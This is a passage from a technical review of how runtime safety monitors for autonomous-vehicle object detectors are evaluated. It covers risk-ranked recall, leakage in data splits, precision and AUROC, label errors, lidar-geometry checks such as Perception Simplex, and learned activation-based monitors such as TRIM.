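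Risk Ranked Recall replaces the fixed corridor with a calculation of what could hit the car before it stops. Bansal and colleagues estimate the stopping time from the car's speed *v*, a maximum acceleration or braking rate *a* of 7.5 m/s² and a computing delay *l* of 0.1 seconds:

*T* = (*v* + *al*)/*a* + *l*

The method puts each labelled object into one of three ranks. An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide within a set time, about 2 seconds at 50 km/h, by keeping their present speed and heading. It poses a potential risk if the two could collide when each accelerates as hard as possible in any direction. To check this, the method draws a circle around each one's predicted position and tests whether the circles come close enough for the two bodies to touch. The radius of each circle is ½*at*², where *a* is the maximum acceleration and *t* is the time elapsed, so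 it grows to 15 metres after 2 seconds. All other objects go into the lowest rank. The method calculates recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, separately for each rank.

Bansal and colleagues sorted 27,973 labelled objects by collision risk, using front-camera images from 24 Waymo sequences. Of these objects, 952 posed a potential risk of collision and none posed an imminent one. A detector that missed all 952 and found everything else would have an ordinary recall of 96.6%. They also tested detectors on images of different resolutions. Ordinary recall varied more than recall for the objects at potential risk, probably because low resolution mainly hides small, distant objects.

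The absence of imminent risks is a serious gap but not a surprising one, because recorded cars are rarely two seconds from a crash that neither side is acting to avoid. With no objects in that rank, its recall would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bansal and colleagues conclude that researchers need synthetic data for such situations.

### Keeping whole segments apart

Many monitors learn from examples, so researchers use some of the marked frames for training and others for the test. Dividing the frames at random would make the test results badly misleading. A car waiting at a red light for a whole Waymo segment produces about 200 almost identical frames. If one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the monitor can get the test frame right by memorising the training frame.

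*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that frames from one sequence share objects, weather and road, and compares dividing frames at random with keeping whole sequences together. Treating each sequence as one independent unit greatly reduces the apparent amount of evidence. The study's KITTI validation data contain 3,769 frames but only 45 drives.

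Yatbaz and colleagues put each nuScenes scene entirely in one split. They train the monitor on 560 scenes, choose its settings on another 140 and test it on a further 150. Testing on separate scenes keeps the choice of settings from inflating the final score. The detector's training segments also have to stay out of the test, since a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on frames it was trained on.

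Researchers can check whether test images have accidentally leaked into the training set by computing a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) deliberately moves some test images from the Cirrus driving dataset into the training set, then compares each training image's hash with each test image's hash.

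Separate segments can still show the same street. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained planners on the original division of the data and on a new one that keeps training and test areas separate, then tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three planners that use cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the new division, while a planner with no sensor input scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the planners, the difference between versions was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same place in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is strong evidence that it had memorised places.

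These results concern planners, but a monitor could take the same shortcut. It might learn that the detector often misses people beside a particular hedge and raise an alarm whenever the hedge appears. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found an overlap of about 85% in the standard nuScenes split, which Yatbaz and colleagues use for their test. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) provides geographically separate splits of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Waymo took its 150 original test segments from a separate area but withholds their labels, so a team that wants the same protection has to split the labelled segments by location itself.

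### From alarms to scores

The monitor runs on the test frames without access to the labels, and the researchers compare its output with the error marks. If a monitor gives one alarm per frame, any alarm on an error frame counts as correct, even if something other than the error triggered it. For example, if the detector misses a cyclist on the left and the monitor reacts to a harmless reflection on the right, the test records a correct alarm.

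Three quantities describe the result at a given alarm threshold. The monitor's recall, *r*, is the share of error frames on which it raises an alarm. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of error-free frames on which it raises one. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of all frames that contain an error. Recall means little without the false alarm rate. In tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, one simple baseline caught 98% of the error frames only because it also raised an alarm on 99% of the error-free frames.

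Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In a test of *N* frames, *pN* contain an error and the monitor catches *rpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* frames produce *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

*P* = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The best monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues had a recall of 66.1% and a false alarm rate of 37.0% on data where the detector made errors in 15.25% of frames. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was therefore about 24%. If the detector made errors in only 1% of frames, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 1.8%. For half its alarms to be correct in that case, the monitor would need a false alarm rate below 0.7% at the same recall. Precision measured on a dataset selected for difficult traffic can therefore be far higher than on ordinary roads.

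Researchers often want to judge a monitor's raw scores without choosing an alarm threshold. They can use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error-free one. Suppose two error frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three error-free frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one error frame and one error-free frame, and the error frame scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a monitor that scores every error frame above every error-free frame has an AUROC of 1.

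AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing monitors on different datasets. But it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no carmaker would use. Researchers therefore often also lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the error frames (95% recall) and report the false alarm rate at that threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues find this threshold using the test labels, which is fine for comparing monitors. A carmaker would have to set it on earlier data, and recall on new roads could be well below 95%.

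### Scoring the effect on the car

Guerin and colleagues propose three scores that measure how a monitor affects the whole vehicle. They assign each frame's outcome a safety value and a mission value. The mission value measures how well the car progresses on its journey.

- **Safety gain** is the average safety value with the monitor minus the average without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the average safety value with perfect perception minus the average with the real detector and monitor.
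- **Availability cost** is the average mission value without the monitor minus the average with it.

In the simplest version, a frame's safety value is 0 if the detector made an error and the monitor stayed silent, and 1 otherwise. Its mission value is 0 if the monitor raised a false alarm, and 1 otherwise. The three scores then reduce to quantities already defined:

safety gain = *rp*  
residual hazard = (1 − *r*)*p*  
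availability cost = *f*(1 − *p*)

For the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, these are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.31. This version treats every error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as equally harmful, which is rarely true. With the general definitions, researchers can instead use other values, such as whether the car crashed.

Guerin and colleagues tried this in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in 53 runs, most of which included a disturbance to the camera image, such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when a box appeared suddenly in front of the car. The monitor did well when scored on detector errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. It caught about three quarters of the errors, with a false alarm rate of about 9%.

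The same monitor did much worse when the team scored it on accidents. Without the monitor, 15% of runs would have ended in a collision, and it prevented only half of those. It also cut the time the car spent driving by 80%, because it had a false alarm rate of 9% per frame and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Researchers can calculate the simpler scores from a driving log, but not the scores based on accidents, because the recorded car can't respond to an alarm.

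### When the labels are wrong

All the scores based on error marks depend on correct labels. As with the model-drawn boxes in Waymo's Motion Dataset, a missing label can hide a real error and make a correct alarm count as false. If a label is misplaced or badly sized, the detector may find the object but produce a box that doesn't match the label, so the researchers record a miss that never happened.

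Missing labels are the most common kind of error in some well-known datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel the camera images of four datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60%. Part of this increase comes from areas that KITTI's creators had deliberately left unlabelled and marked "don't care". When the team counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the labellers largely agreed on, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of the original number. Missing labels are therefore a much smaller problem than the 60% suggests for a monitor test that excludes the "don't care" areas and tiny objects.

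Boxes around moving objects can be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, during which a car on a motorway travels 3 metres. If a labeller fits the box to points from the beginning or end of the scan, the box doesn't show where the car was at the frame's timestamp. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in Argoverse 2, a truck dataset and a private dataset (*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They studied only ten sequences from each and chose the fastest ones from Argoverse 2, so errors this large are probably uncommon in city traffic. Adding random errors of a similar size to the Argoverse 2 validation labels lowered a leading detector's measured average precision from 30.5 to 26.0.

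Some boxes in Waymo's labels appear to include mirrors and antennas. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) gives the example of a Ford pickup with a labelled height of 2.72 metres, 0.92 metres more than expected, apparently because of its antenna. A detector that drew a perfect box around the truck's body would get an IoU of 1.80/2.72, or 0.66. Waymo's usual threshold for vehicles is 0.7, so the truck would count as missed.

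Errors in the labeled boxes matter most when the detector is good, because real misses are then rare. In a test of 10,000 frames, for example, the detector might miss a real object in 100, while faulty boxes create false misses in another 300. Monitor A catches 90% of the real misses and raises an alarm on 5% of all other frames. Monitor B, trained on the same kind of faulty labels, has learned to raise an alarm when a pickup with a tall antenna appears.

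| Type of frame | Frames | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real miss | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| False miss caused by a label | 300 | 15 | 240 |
| No miss | 9,600 | 480 | 480 |
| **Recall according to the labels** | | 105/400 = 26% | 290/400 = 73% |
| **Recall of real misses** | | 90% | 50% |

The test ranks B far above A, and the false alarm rate does not reveal the problem, because it is 5% for both monitors on the frames marked as error-free. The assumed ratio of three false misses to one real miss is not extreme. When *Perception Simplex* (2022) tested a lidar-based check on 16 Waymo segments, inaccurate labels explained 153 of the 163 apparent misses.

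### Finding the bad labels

Checking every label by hand would cost too much, so researchers use software to pick out the suspicious ones. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns what plausible objects look like from existing labels, even if some of those labels are wrong.

To search for missing labels, the Fixy system first runs a detector on the recording. It groups overlapping human labels and detections within each frame, then links the groups over time into tracks. A user chooses a few features, such as the volume of a box and the speed of an object, and Fixy uses the existing labels to estimate how common each value is for each class. It discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest by plausibility. A track that stays the size of a truck and moves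 at a truck's speed is probably a truck that the labeller overlooked.

The plausibility score is the average logarithm of the feature values' likelihoods. In the paper's example, a detector finds an unlabelled truck in two consecutive frames. The likelihoods are 0.37 and 0.39 for the two volumes and 0.21 for the speed, so the score is (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21)/3, or −1.17. Averaging allows Fixy to compare short tracks with long ones. To search for wrong boxes drawn by a model, Fixy reverses the ranking, so that a box whose volume changes wildly from frame to frame comes first. This search could help with datasets such as Waymo's Motion, where a model drew the labels.

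Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from the public Lyft Level 5 dataset and 13 from an internal one, all labelled by commercial suppliers. They found missing tracks in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes, and Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions included at least one in each of those scenes. On average, 69% of the top ten were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for hand-written rules. The team also exhaustively searched one 15-second internal scene and found 24 missing tracks, 18 of which Fixy had ranked in the top ten for their class. One of the errors Fixy found was a motorcycle close to the car, visible for less than a second, that the company's own auditors had missed.

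When the task was to find wrong boxes drawn by a model, 82% of the top ten suggestions in five Lyft scenes were correct, compared with 42% for a method that picks out detections of borderline confidence. Some of the wrong boxes had confidence scores as high as 95%. The evidence on recall is weaker because it comes from a single scene.

The search for missing labels can only find objects that the detector used for the search detects. If researchers use the same detector that the monitor checks, the objects it missed will stay unlabelled, so they should use a different detector, ideally one that relies on another sensor.

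In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt and colleagues (2025) tested several other tools on real label errors and found that even the best missed up to 66% of them. The best approach for KITTI was simply to rank unmatched detections by confidence. At its best setting, this found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. Three purpose-built methods did worse, although earlier studies had reported good results for such methods on artificial errors.

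People therefore still have to check some of the frames. A fair check includes the frames where the alarm and the error mark disagree, which for monitor A would be 775 out of 10,000, and a random sample of the frames where they agree. If people checked only the disagreements, every correction would improve the monitor's score, either by removing a missed alarm or by turning a false alarm into a correct one. They would also miss monitor B's 240 undeserved successes, which are among the frames where the alarm and the error mark agree.

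## Monitors that check the detector against lidar geometry

One family of safety monitors relies on the fact that lidar pulses bounce off solid objects whether or not any software recognises the objects. A simple algorithm with no training looks for anything solid in the car's path, and the monitor raises an alarm if the algorithm finds something where the trained detector has reported nothing. The algorithm can't tell a pedestrian from a post, but engineers can work out in advance which objects it will find. Nobody has managed this for the neural networks used as detectors.

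The most fully developed example is *Perception Simplex*, named after Simplex, an older control-system design in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over when a more capable one runs into problems. The researchers reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the driving software had missed or ignored something in the vehicle's path: a truck, a white trailer, a roadside crash cushion and, in Tempe, a pedestrian. They therefore built a monitor that handles only this kind of error.

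A monitor that checks the detector against lidar geometry needs much less information than a planner does. Avoiding a collision requires knowing which parts of the road are occupied, but not what the obstacles are or where one ends and the next begins. The monitor can therefore skip classification, the part of perception that depends most on training data.

### From lidar points to a brake command

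A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each direction gives a column of points. The first step, ground removal, works up each column from the lowest beam and computes the slope between each point and the one below it:

*α* = arctan(Δ*z*/Δ*x*)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a truck. If it changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point as an obstacle, along with every point above it in the column.

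Suppose a lidar 2.18 metres above the road has beams 0.3° apart. One beam meets the road 20 metres ahead, and a box stands half a metre beyond that point. The next beam up hits the box 5 centimetres above the ground. The slope between these two points is about 6°, so the algorithm still classifies the second point as road. The beam after that hits the box at a height of 16 centimetres, directly above the previous point, so the slope is 90° and the algorithm marks an obstacle. Only one beam would hit a plank 10 centimetres high in the same place, so the algorithm would miss it.

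The second step, clustering, groups neighbouring obstacle points and draws a box around each group. The third step compares these boxes with the trained detector's output. The detector passes if it has placed something across enough of the obstacle's width, at the right distance or nearer. Placing an obstacle too near only makes the car cautious, whereas placing it too far away could cause a crash. The check also lets the detector ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, since a car that avoids the front one won't reach the one behind. That reasoning holds only if the hidden object stays where it is, and a pedestrian may walk out from behind a van.

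When the detector has missed an obstacle, the monitor calculates the collision risk using the method from Risk Ranked Recall and brakes if it finds a risk. The geometric detection took 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the main stage of the trained detector.

The monitor releases the brakes as soon as the detector reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. The researchers give the example of a deer that jumps into the road, where hitting it may be better than swerving into traffic. The monitor cannot judge that. But this rule makes it doubtful that the monitor would have helped in Tempe. Uber's software had detected an object but predicted its path wrongly, so a comparison with the object list might well have found nothing missing.

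### The size of obstacle and the safe speed

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows when ground removal is certain to find an obstacle. If an upright obstacle is tall enough for two beams to hit it, the slope must rise from 0° on the road to 90° on the obstacle in two steps. At least one step must be 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold, so the algorithm always marks the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the result depends on the slope from the road to that point.

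Lidar beams spread apart with distance, so the minimum height at which the algorithm is sure to find an obstacle increases. The researchers draw a straight line above this jagged limit, so the algorithm finds any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the top lidar on Waymo's cars, the limit itself stays below half a metre out to the full range of 75 metres. The researchers also repeat the analysis for sloping surfaces, sloping roads, noisy measurements and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a car body.

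A detection distance implies a maximum safe speed. Let *D* be the distance available for stopping, *a* the car's braking deceleration and *L* the longest delay before braking begins. At speed *v*, the car covers *vL* during the delay and *v*²/2*a* while braking. Setting the total equal to *D* and solving for *v* gives:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the example from *Perception Simplex*, *a* is 7.5 m/s², *L* is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. The safe speed is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the gaps between its 32 beams limited the safe speed. With Waymo's 64-beam lidar and the same braking figures, the formula would allow about 120 km/h for obstacles at least half a metre high.

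The delay of 0.01 seconds looks optimistic. In the paper's timings, the slowest runs of the monitor's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds. Brakes also take time to respond, and *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) assumes 0.2 seconds for this. A total delay of 0.25 seconds would lower the safe speed in the example to 58 km/h.

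The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The obstacle is stationary or moving away from the car.
- Every beam that hits something solid within range produces a usable return.
- The obstacle is wide enough to catch a beam, which at 75 metres means just under 18 centimetres for Waymo's lidar.
- At least one beam meets the road in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's top lidar, the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away.

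The proof covers ground removal but not the clustering and noise filtering that follow, so those later steps could still discard an obstacle that ground removal kept.

### The test on Waymo data

Bansal, Kim and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather segments, chosen at random from the 202 in Waymo's validation set. They used so few because they planned to inspect every apparent miss by hand. A detection counted if it covered at least 75% of the labelled object's width as seen from the car and overstated the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, which is 1.1 metres for an object 20 metres away.

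| Stage of the test | Labels |
|---|---|
| All vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those too close for the top lidar | 93,030 |
| Left after removing those with no collision risk | 7,565 |
| Detected | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses | 163 |
| Apparent misses due to an oversized or shifted label | 153 |
| Apparent misses due to a vehicle split into several boxes | 10 |
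| Real misses | 0 |

The researchers measured whether the geometric algorithm finds the labelled obstacles, without using a trained detector. If it finds all of them, a monitor built on it has the information needed to catch any detector's misses. The result therefore stays valid when a software update replaces the detector. However, the researchers did not test the step that compares the algorithm's obstacles with the detector's boxes. A detector's box around a neighbouring object could cover a missed obstacle and prevent the monitor from raising an alarm.

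Bansal and colleagues give reasons for setting aside the 163 apparent misses. In one case, the detection covered 73.5% of the label, just below the limit, because the labelled box was larger than the vehicle. A slight label error could exceed the distance allowance close to the car, where the allowance is smallest. The ten split boxes all came from one vehicle in consecutive frames. The automatic comparison had excluded one of the vehicle's boxes for being too far away, but the boxes together covered the vehicle, and the algorithm had not misclassified any of its points as road.

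These explanations are plausible and fit the other evidence of oversized boxes in Waymo's labels. But the people who reclassified the misses were testing their own algorithm, and they describe no similar inspection of the 7,402 successes, so corrections could only raise the score. Before the corrections, the algorithm found 97.8% of the relevant labels. Its true rate of detecting that an obstacle exists is probably much closer to 100%, but an independent check of both the misses and the successes would be stronger evidence than the count of zero misses after reclassification.

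### What the zero leaves out

This was a weak test of the height limit, because nearly all vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are well over half a metre tall. The researchers call the absence of misses unsurprising for this reason. A dropped plank or a tyre lying flat would be a much harder test, but Waymo's 3D labels have no class for road debris.

The researchers also removed 5,194 labels for being too close, which leaves another gap because people and cars within 6.7 metres matter a great deal at low speed. They suggest covering this area with the short-range lidars that Waymo's cars also carry, but they tested only the top lidar. The remaining labels contain many repeated views of the same objects in little more than five minutes of driving, so even a perfect score can't rule out occasional misses.

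The guarantee requires usable lidar returns, but fog, rain, dust and smoke can weaken a pulse until the lidar no longer registers it, or reflect it early. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb that the range shrinks in proportion to how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the beam. With typical values, haze would cut the simulated lidar's range from 100 metres to 10 and the safe speed from 64 km/h to about 44. Dense fog would cut the range to 1 metre, which is less than the 3.9 metres at which the lowest beam reaches the road, so the guarantee would no longer apply at any speed. The monitor would also need a reliable way to tell how thick the fog was, which the researchers leave to other work.

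The most serious omission is that neither paper reports how often the algorithm detected obstacles on an empty road in Waymo's recordings. An algorithm that marked the whole road as an obstacle would also have had no misses on these 16 segments. Bansal, Kim and colleagues list fewer false detections as a goal for future work. Researchers could measure the false alarm rate without a simulator by replaying segments and counting the boxes the algorithm places on road that the recorded car then drove over.

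### Learned filters that can only add points

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) did measure false detections in *Safe Perception*. Their monitor also starts with the height and slope of lidar points, and scores each point by how likely it is to belong to an obstacle. Points on the road surface or high enough for the car to pass underneath score zero, and points clearly between those heights score one. For points just above the road, where a kerb and a slight slope can look alike, the score depends on the slope.

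Two neural networks help the monitor decide which doubtful lidar points to keep. One reads the lidar data and estimates which patches of ground have an object on them. The other assigns a class, such as car or road, to each pixel of the camera image, and the monitor looks up the pixel that matches each lidar point. Relying on trained networks to check another trained network could undermine the check, so the monitor limits their influence. It always keeps a point with a geometric score above 0.9, so a network error cannot remove that point. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.9, it keeps the point only if the networks give enough support.

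The monitor converts the remaining points into a grid of occupied cells and compares it with the detector's object list. The team tested it on recordings from Lyft, using only road areas up to 36 metres ahead of the car and 8.5 metres to the side. The detector was PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data. The table shows how much the detector's minimum confidence score affects the results.

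| System | Missed objects out of 3,046 | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry alone, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Geometry alone, default setting | 15 | 41 |
| Geometry with both networks | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars, minimum score 0.2 | 20 | 115 |
| PointPillars, minimum score 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars (0.2) with the full monitor | 4 | 124 |
| PointPillars (0.5) with the full monitor | 4 | 62 |

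At a minimum score of 0.5, the monitor found 86 of the 90 objects that PointPillars had missed, but it also produced 53 more false detections. Raising the minimum score by 0.1 was enough to make PointPillars miss a truck directly ahead, and at 0.3 it missed a clearly visible cyclist. The four objects the monitor missed were all heavily occluded vehicles, each behind a closer car that the monitor had found.

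Buerkle and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 2%, but this is the share of the monitor's detections that were false (59 of 3,101), so it isn't comparable with the 37% false alarm rate Yatbaz and colleagues found for their monitor. Some of the false detections came from low branches, roadside plants and spray from a car ahead on a wet road. A test in dry, clear weather would not show how often spray causes an alarm.

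Two features of the test make the results look better than they might be on new roads. The test counted an object as found if a single occupied cell touched its labelled box, a far looser standard than covering 75% of its width. The team also took about 5% of the frames from every Lyft scene for testing, so the networks trained on other frames from the same scenes. The geometric filter needs no training, so its 15 misses and 41 false detections are more trustworthy than the networks' figures, although the team may have tuned its thresholds on similar data.

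### Deciding which obstacles deserve the brakes

False alarms can also come from real objects that pose no danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that *Perception Simplex* brakes too readily because it doesn't know where the lanes are. In a simulated test with an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, a car with the older monitor completed its route in one of ten runs. Their new version takes lane positions from the trained driving system. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. With this version, the car completed its route in seven of ten runs.

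Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor to rely on the software it is checking. Bansal and colleagues argue that this case is acceptable because obstacle detection doesn't depend on lane detection or the reverse, and because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. They also work out the cost when both functions fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to unsafe driving, *f*₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error also disables the monitor. The probability of unsafe driving is then:

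- *f*₁ with the older monitor
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with the new one
- *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) with no monitor.

If all three values were 0.5, the results would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The extra risk is small if double failures are rare, but they may not be, because the simulated car used one model and the same sensors to estimate both lanes and obstacles. Low sun or a snow-covered road could plausibly make both estimates wrong at once. The analysis also assumes that obstacles stay still, so a pedestrian waiting in the next lane would only make the car slow down.

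Pan and colleagues' monitor uses the car's planned path instead of lane detection. It calculates the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width on bends, and keeps only the lidar points inside it. Without using the detector's object list, it groups these points into objects, tracks them and brakes if one is in the way and time is running out. In simulations with an obstacle at the strip's outer edge, the full calculation prevented every collision, while a version using a simpler four-sided zone detected the obstacle too late to prevent a collision in 36.1% of runs.

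Moving obstacles were much harder for the monitor to handle. Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking car ahead and 200,000 with a target about the size of a pedestrian crossing the road. Among the collisions that prompt braking could have avoided, the monitor gave no brake command in 0.05% of those with a car ahead and 24.2% of those with a crossing target. It braked needlessly in 1.12% of the crossings that would have ended safely.

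The researchers accept the high miss rate because they want few needless stops and expect the main driving system to deal with most crossings first. The monitor usually waits for several lidar scans to agree, and when it braked for a crossing target, it did so on average only 0.35 seconds before impact. The simulation sampled speeds and distances uniformly from fixed ranges, so its percentages don't predict rates on real streets. They do show that a guarantee for stationary obstacles may give little protection to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

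### Blind spots that the sensors share

Checking one sensor against another helps most when they fail in different situations. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar results on three public datasets. The share of pedestrians that only the camera detected was 13.7% in nuScenes, 11.2% in KITTI and 14.8% in Waymo's data. For cars it was between 3.8% and 5.3%. This is consistent with the zero misses in the 16 Waymo segments, because the comparison includes objects more than 50 metres away, while the earlier test kept only those that could hit the car. The higher share for pedestrians suggests that a lidar check is weaker for them than for cars.

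Disagreements between the sensors are also partly predictable. A model trained on nuScenes to predict them scored 0.612 on Waymo's data without retraining and 0.672 after retraining, where 1 means no false or missed predictions. Within 10 metres of the car, the number of lidar points mattered most to the predictions, and beyond 50 metres, distance did. A monitor could perhaps use such a model to treat an unexpected disagreement close to the car as more serious than an expected one far away.

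Designers still tend to base the final safety decision on lidar. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose monitor and backup controller do not use the camera, because distance estimates from cameras have larger errors. The software reduces the lidar point cloud to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. This is easy to analyse but far too coarse for a car in traffic.

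If the trained detector and the monitor use the same lidar, a dirty or broken sensor can make both miss objects, and *Synergistic Simplex* explicitly assumes that no sensor fails. Pan and colleagues reduce this risk by giving their monitor its own lidar, mounted low at the front, where it can also detect objects in the roof lidar's blind spot. Fog can still affect a second lidar, so radar would be a better second sensor in those conditions. Waymo's Perception Dataset has no radar data, however, so researchers would have to test a radar check on another dataset, such as nuScenes.

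## Monitors that learn to predict the detector's errors

A learned monitor estimates how likely it is that the detector has missed something, whereas a lidar check searches for the missed object itself. To build a learned monitor, researchers train a small network on frames already marked as errors or error-free. On the road, the network takes only the detector's internal activations as input and outputs a score.

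### Why confidence scores are not enough

The detector's own confidence would be a simpler signal, but a missed pedestrian may have no confidence score. Yatbaz and colleagues used a low maximum score in a frame as a sign of detector error. This gave an AUROC of 0.436 on nuScenes, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and averaging over four frames lowered it to 0.423. Reversing the single-frame ranking would raise the AUROC to only 0.564.

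The highest score is an especially poor summary of the detector's confidence scores, though, and these scores can be more useful if a monitor learns to predict errors from them. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) tested a trained monitor that they describe as using only confidence scores. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 across two camera detectors and two datasets.

### From stored patterns to learned ones

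*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early way to monitor a network using its activations. For each training image that the network got right, the method records which neurons near the output were on. At run time, the monitor accepts a pattern only if it differs from a stored one by no more than a set number of neurons. The method needs no examples of errors, but it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

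*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* compares a monitor trained on a detector's labelled misses with three methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, the monitor predicted whether the detector had missed a person with an AUROC of 0.93, while the other methods reached only 0.53 to 0.54. The monitor converts the detector's activations and the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, into 64 numbers each, and raises an alarm when the angle between the two lists is wide. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector had found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. These are good results, but the photographs aren't driving recordings, and a car would have to run a second large model beside its detector.

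One group has done most of the driving research on activations. Its *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (2023) set a camera detector's weakest activations to zero before training the monitor, and reported 14% fewer missed errors on BDD100K. When Keser and Knoll tried the same step, AUROC fell slightly in three of their four tests.

Lidar points are sparse, so most of a lidar detector's activations are already zero, and these detectors needed a different approach. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors that used different layers of the detector. On nuScenes, a monitor using the whole activation map from a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.933, against 0.892 for the last layer. Earlier layers have finer spatial detail, which probably helps with small objects.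 Reducing the last layer's map to a few summary statistics lowered the AUROC to 0.732.

### Five statistics and four frames

TRIM, the group's monitor from October 2026, uses summary statistics again because processing whole maps over time takes a lot of computation. It monitors a frozen version of CenterPoint, a lidar detector that locates the centre of each object and then estimates its box.

CenterPoint converts the lidar points into a grid seen from above and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. TRIM copies 128 channels from an early block, 256 from a middle block and 256 from a later stage called the neck.

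TRIM computes the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel over the whole grid. This reduces a frame to 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers. The best version leaves out the neck and uses 1,920. TRIM also rescales the numbers from each layer so that no layer dominates.

A small temporal convolutional network then takes the numbers from four consecutive labelled frames, spanning 1.5 seconds. It combines information from neighbouring moments, using only the present and the past. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. Only 13.5% of the training frames contained a miss, so the researchers balanced the training samples and gave extra weight to frames that the network scored inaccurately.

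The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card. But the statistics discard position. A missed pedestrian would hardly change a channel's mean, because it occupies a tiny part of the grid. TRIM therefore probably detects the kinds of scene in which CenterPoint tends to miss things, rather than the missed pedestrian. The statistics also include the areas beside and behind the car, although the error marks cover only the corridor ahead.

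### The nuScenes test

On the 150 test scenes, which contained 918 error frames, TRIM had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same network given a single frame. A method with no trained network, which measured how far a frame's statistics were from those of error-free training frames, scored 0.617.

Most of the benefit came from the second frame. In the version with all three sets of channels, AUROC rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two, then stayed between 0.692 and 0.697 as more frames were added, up to eight.

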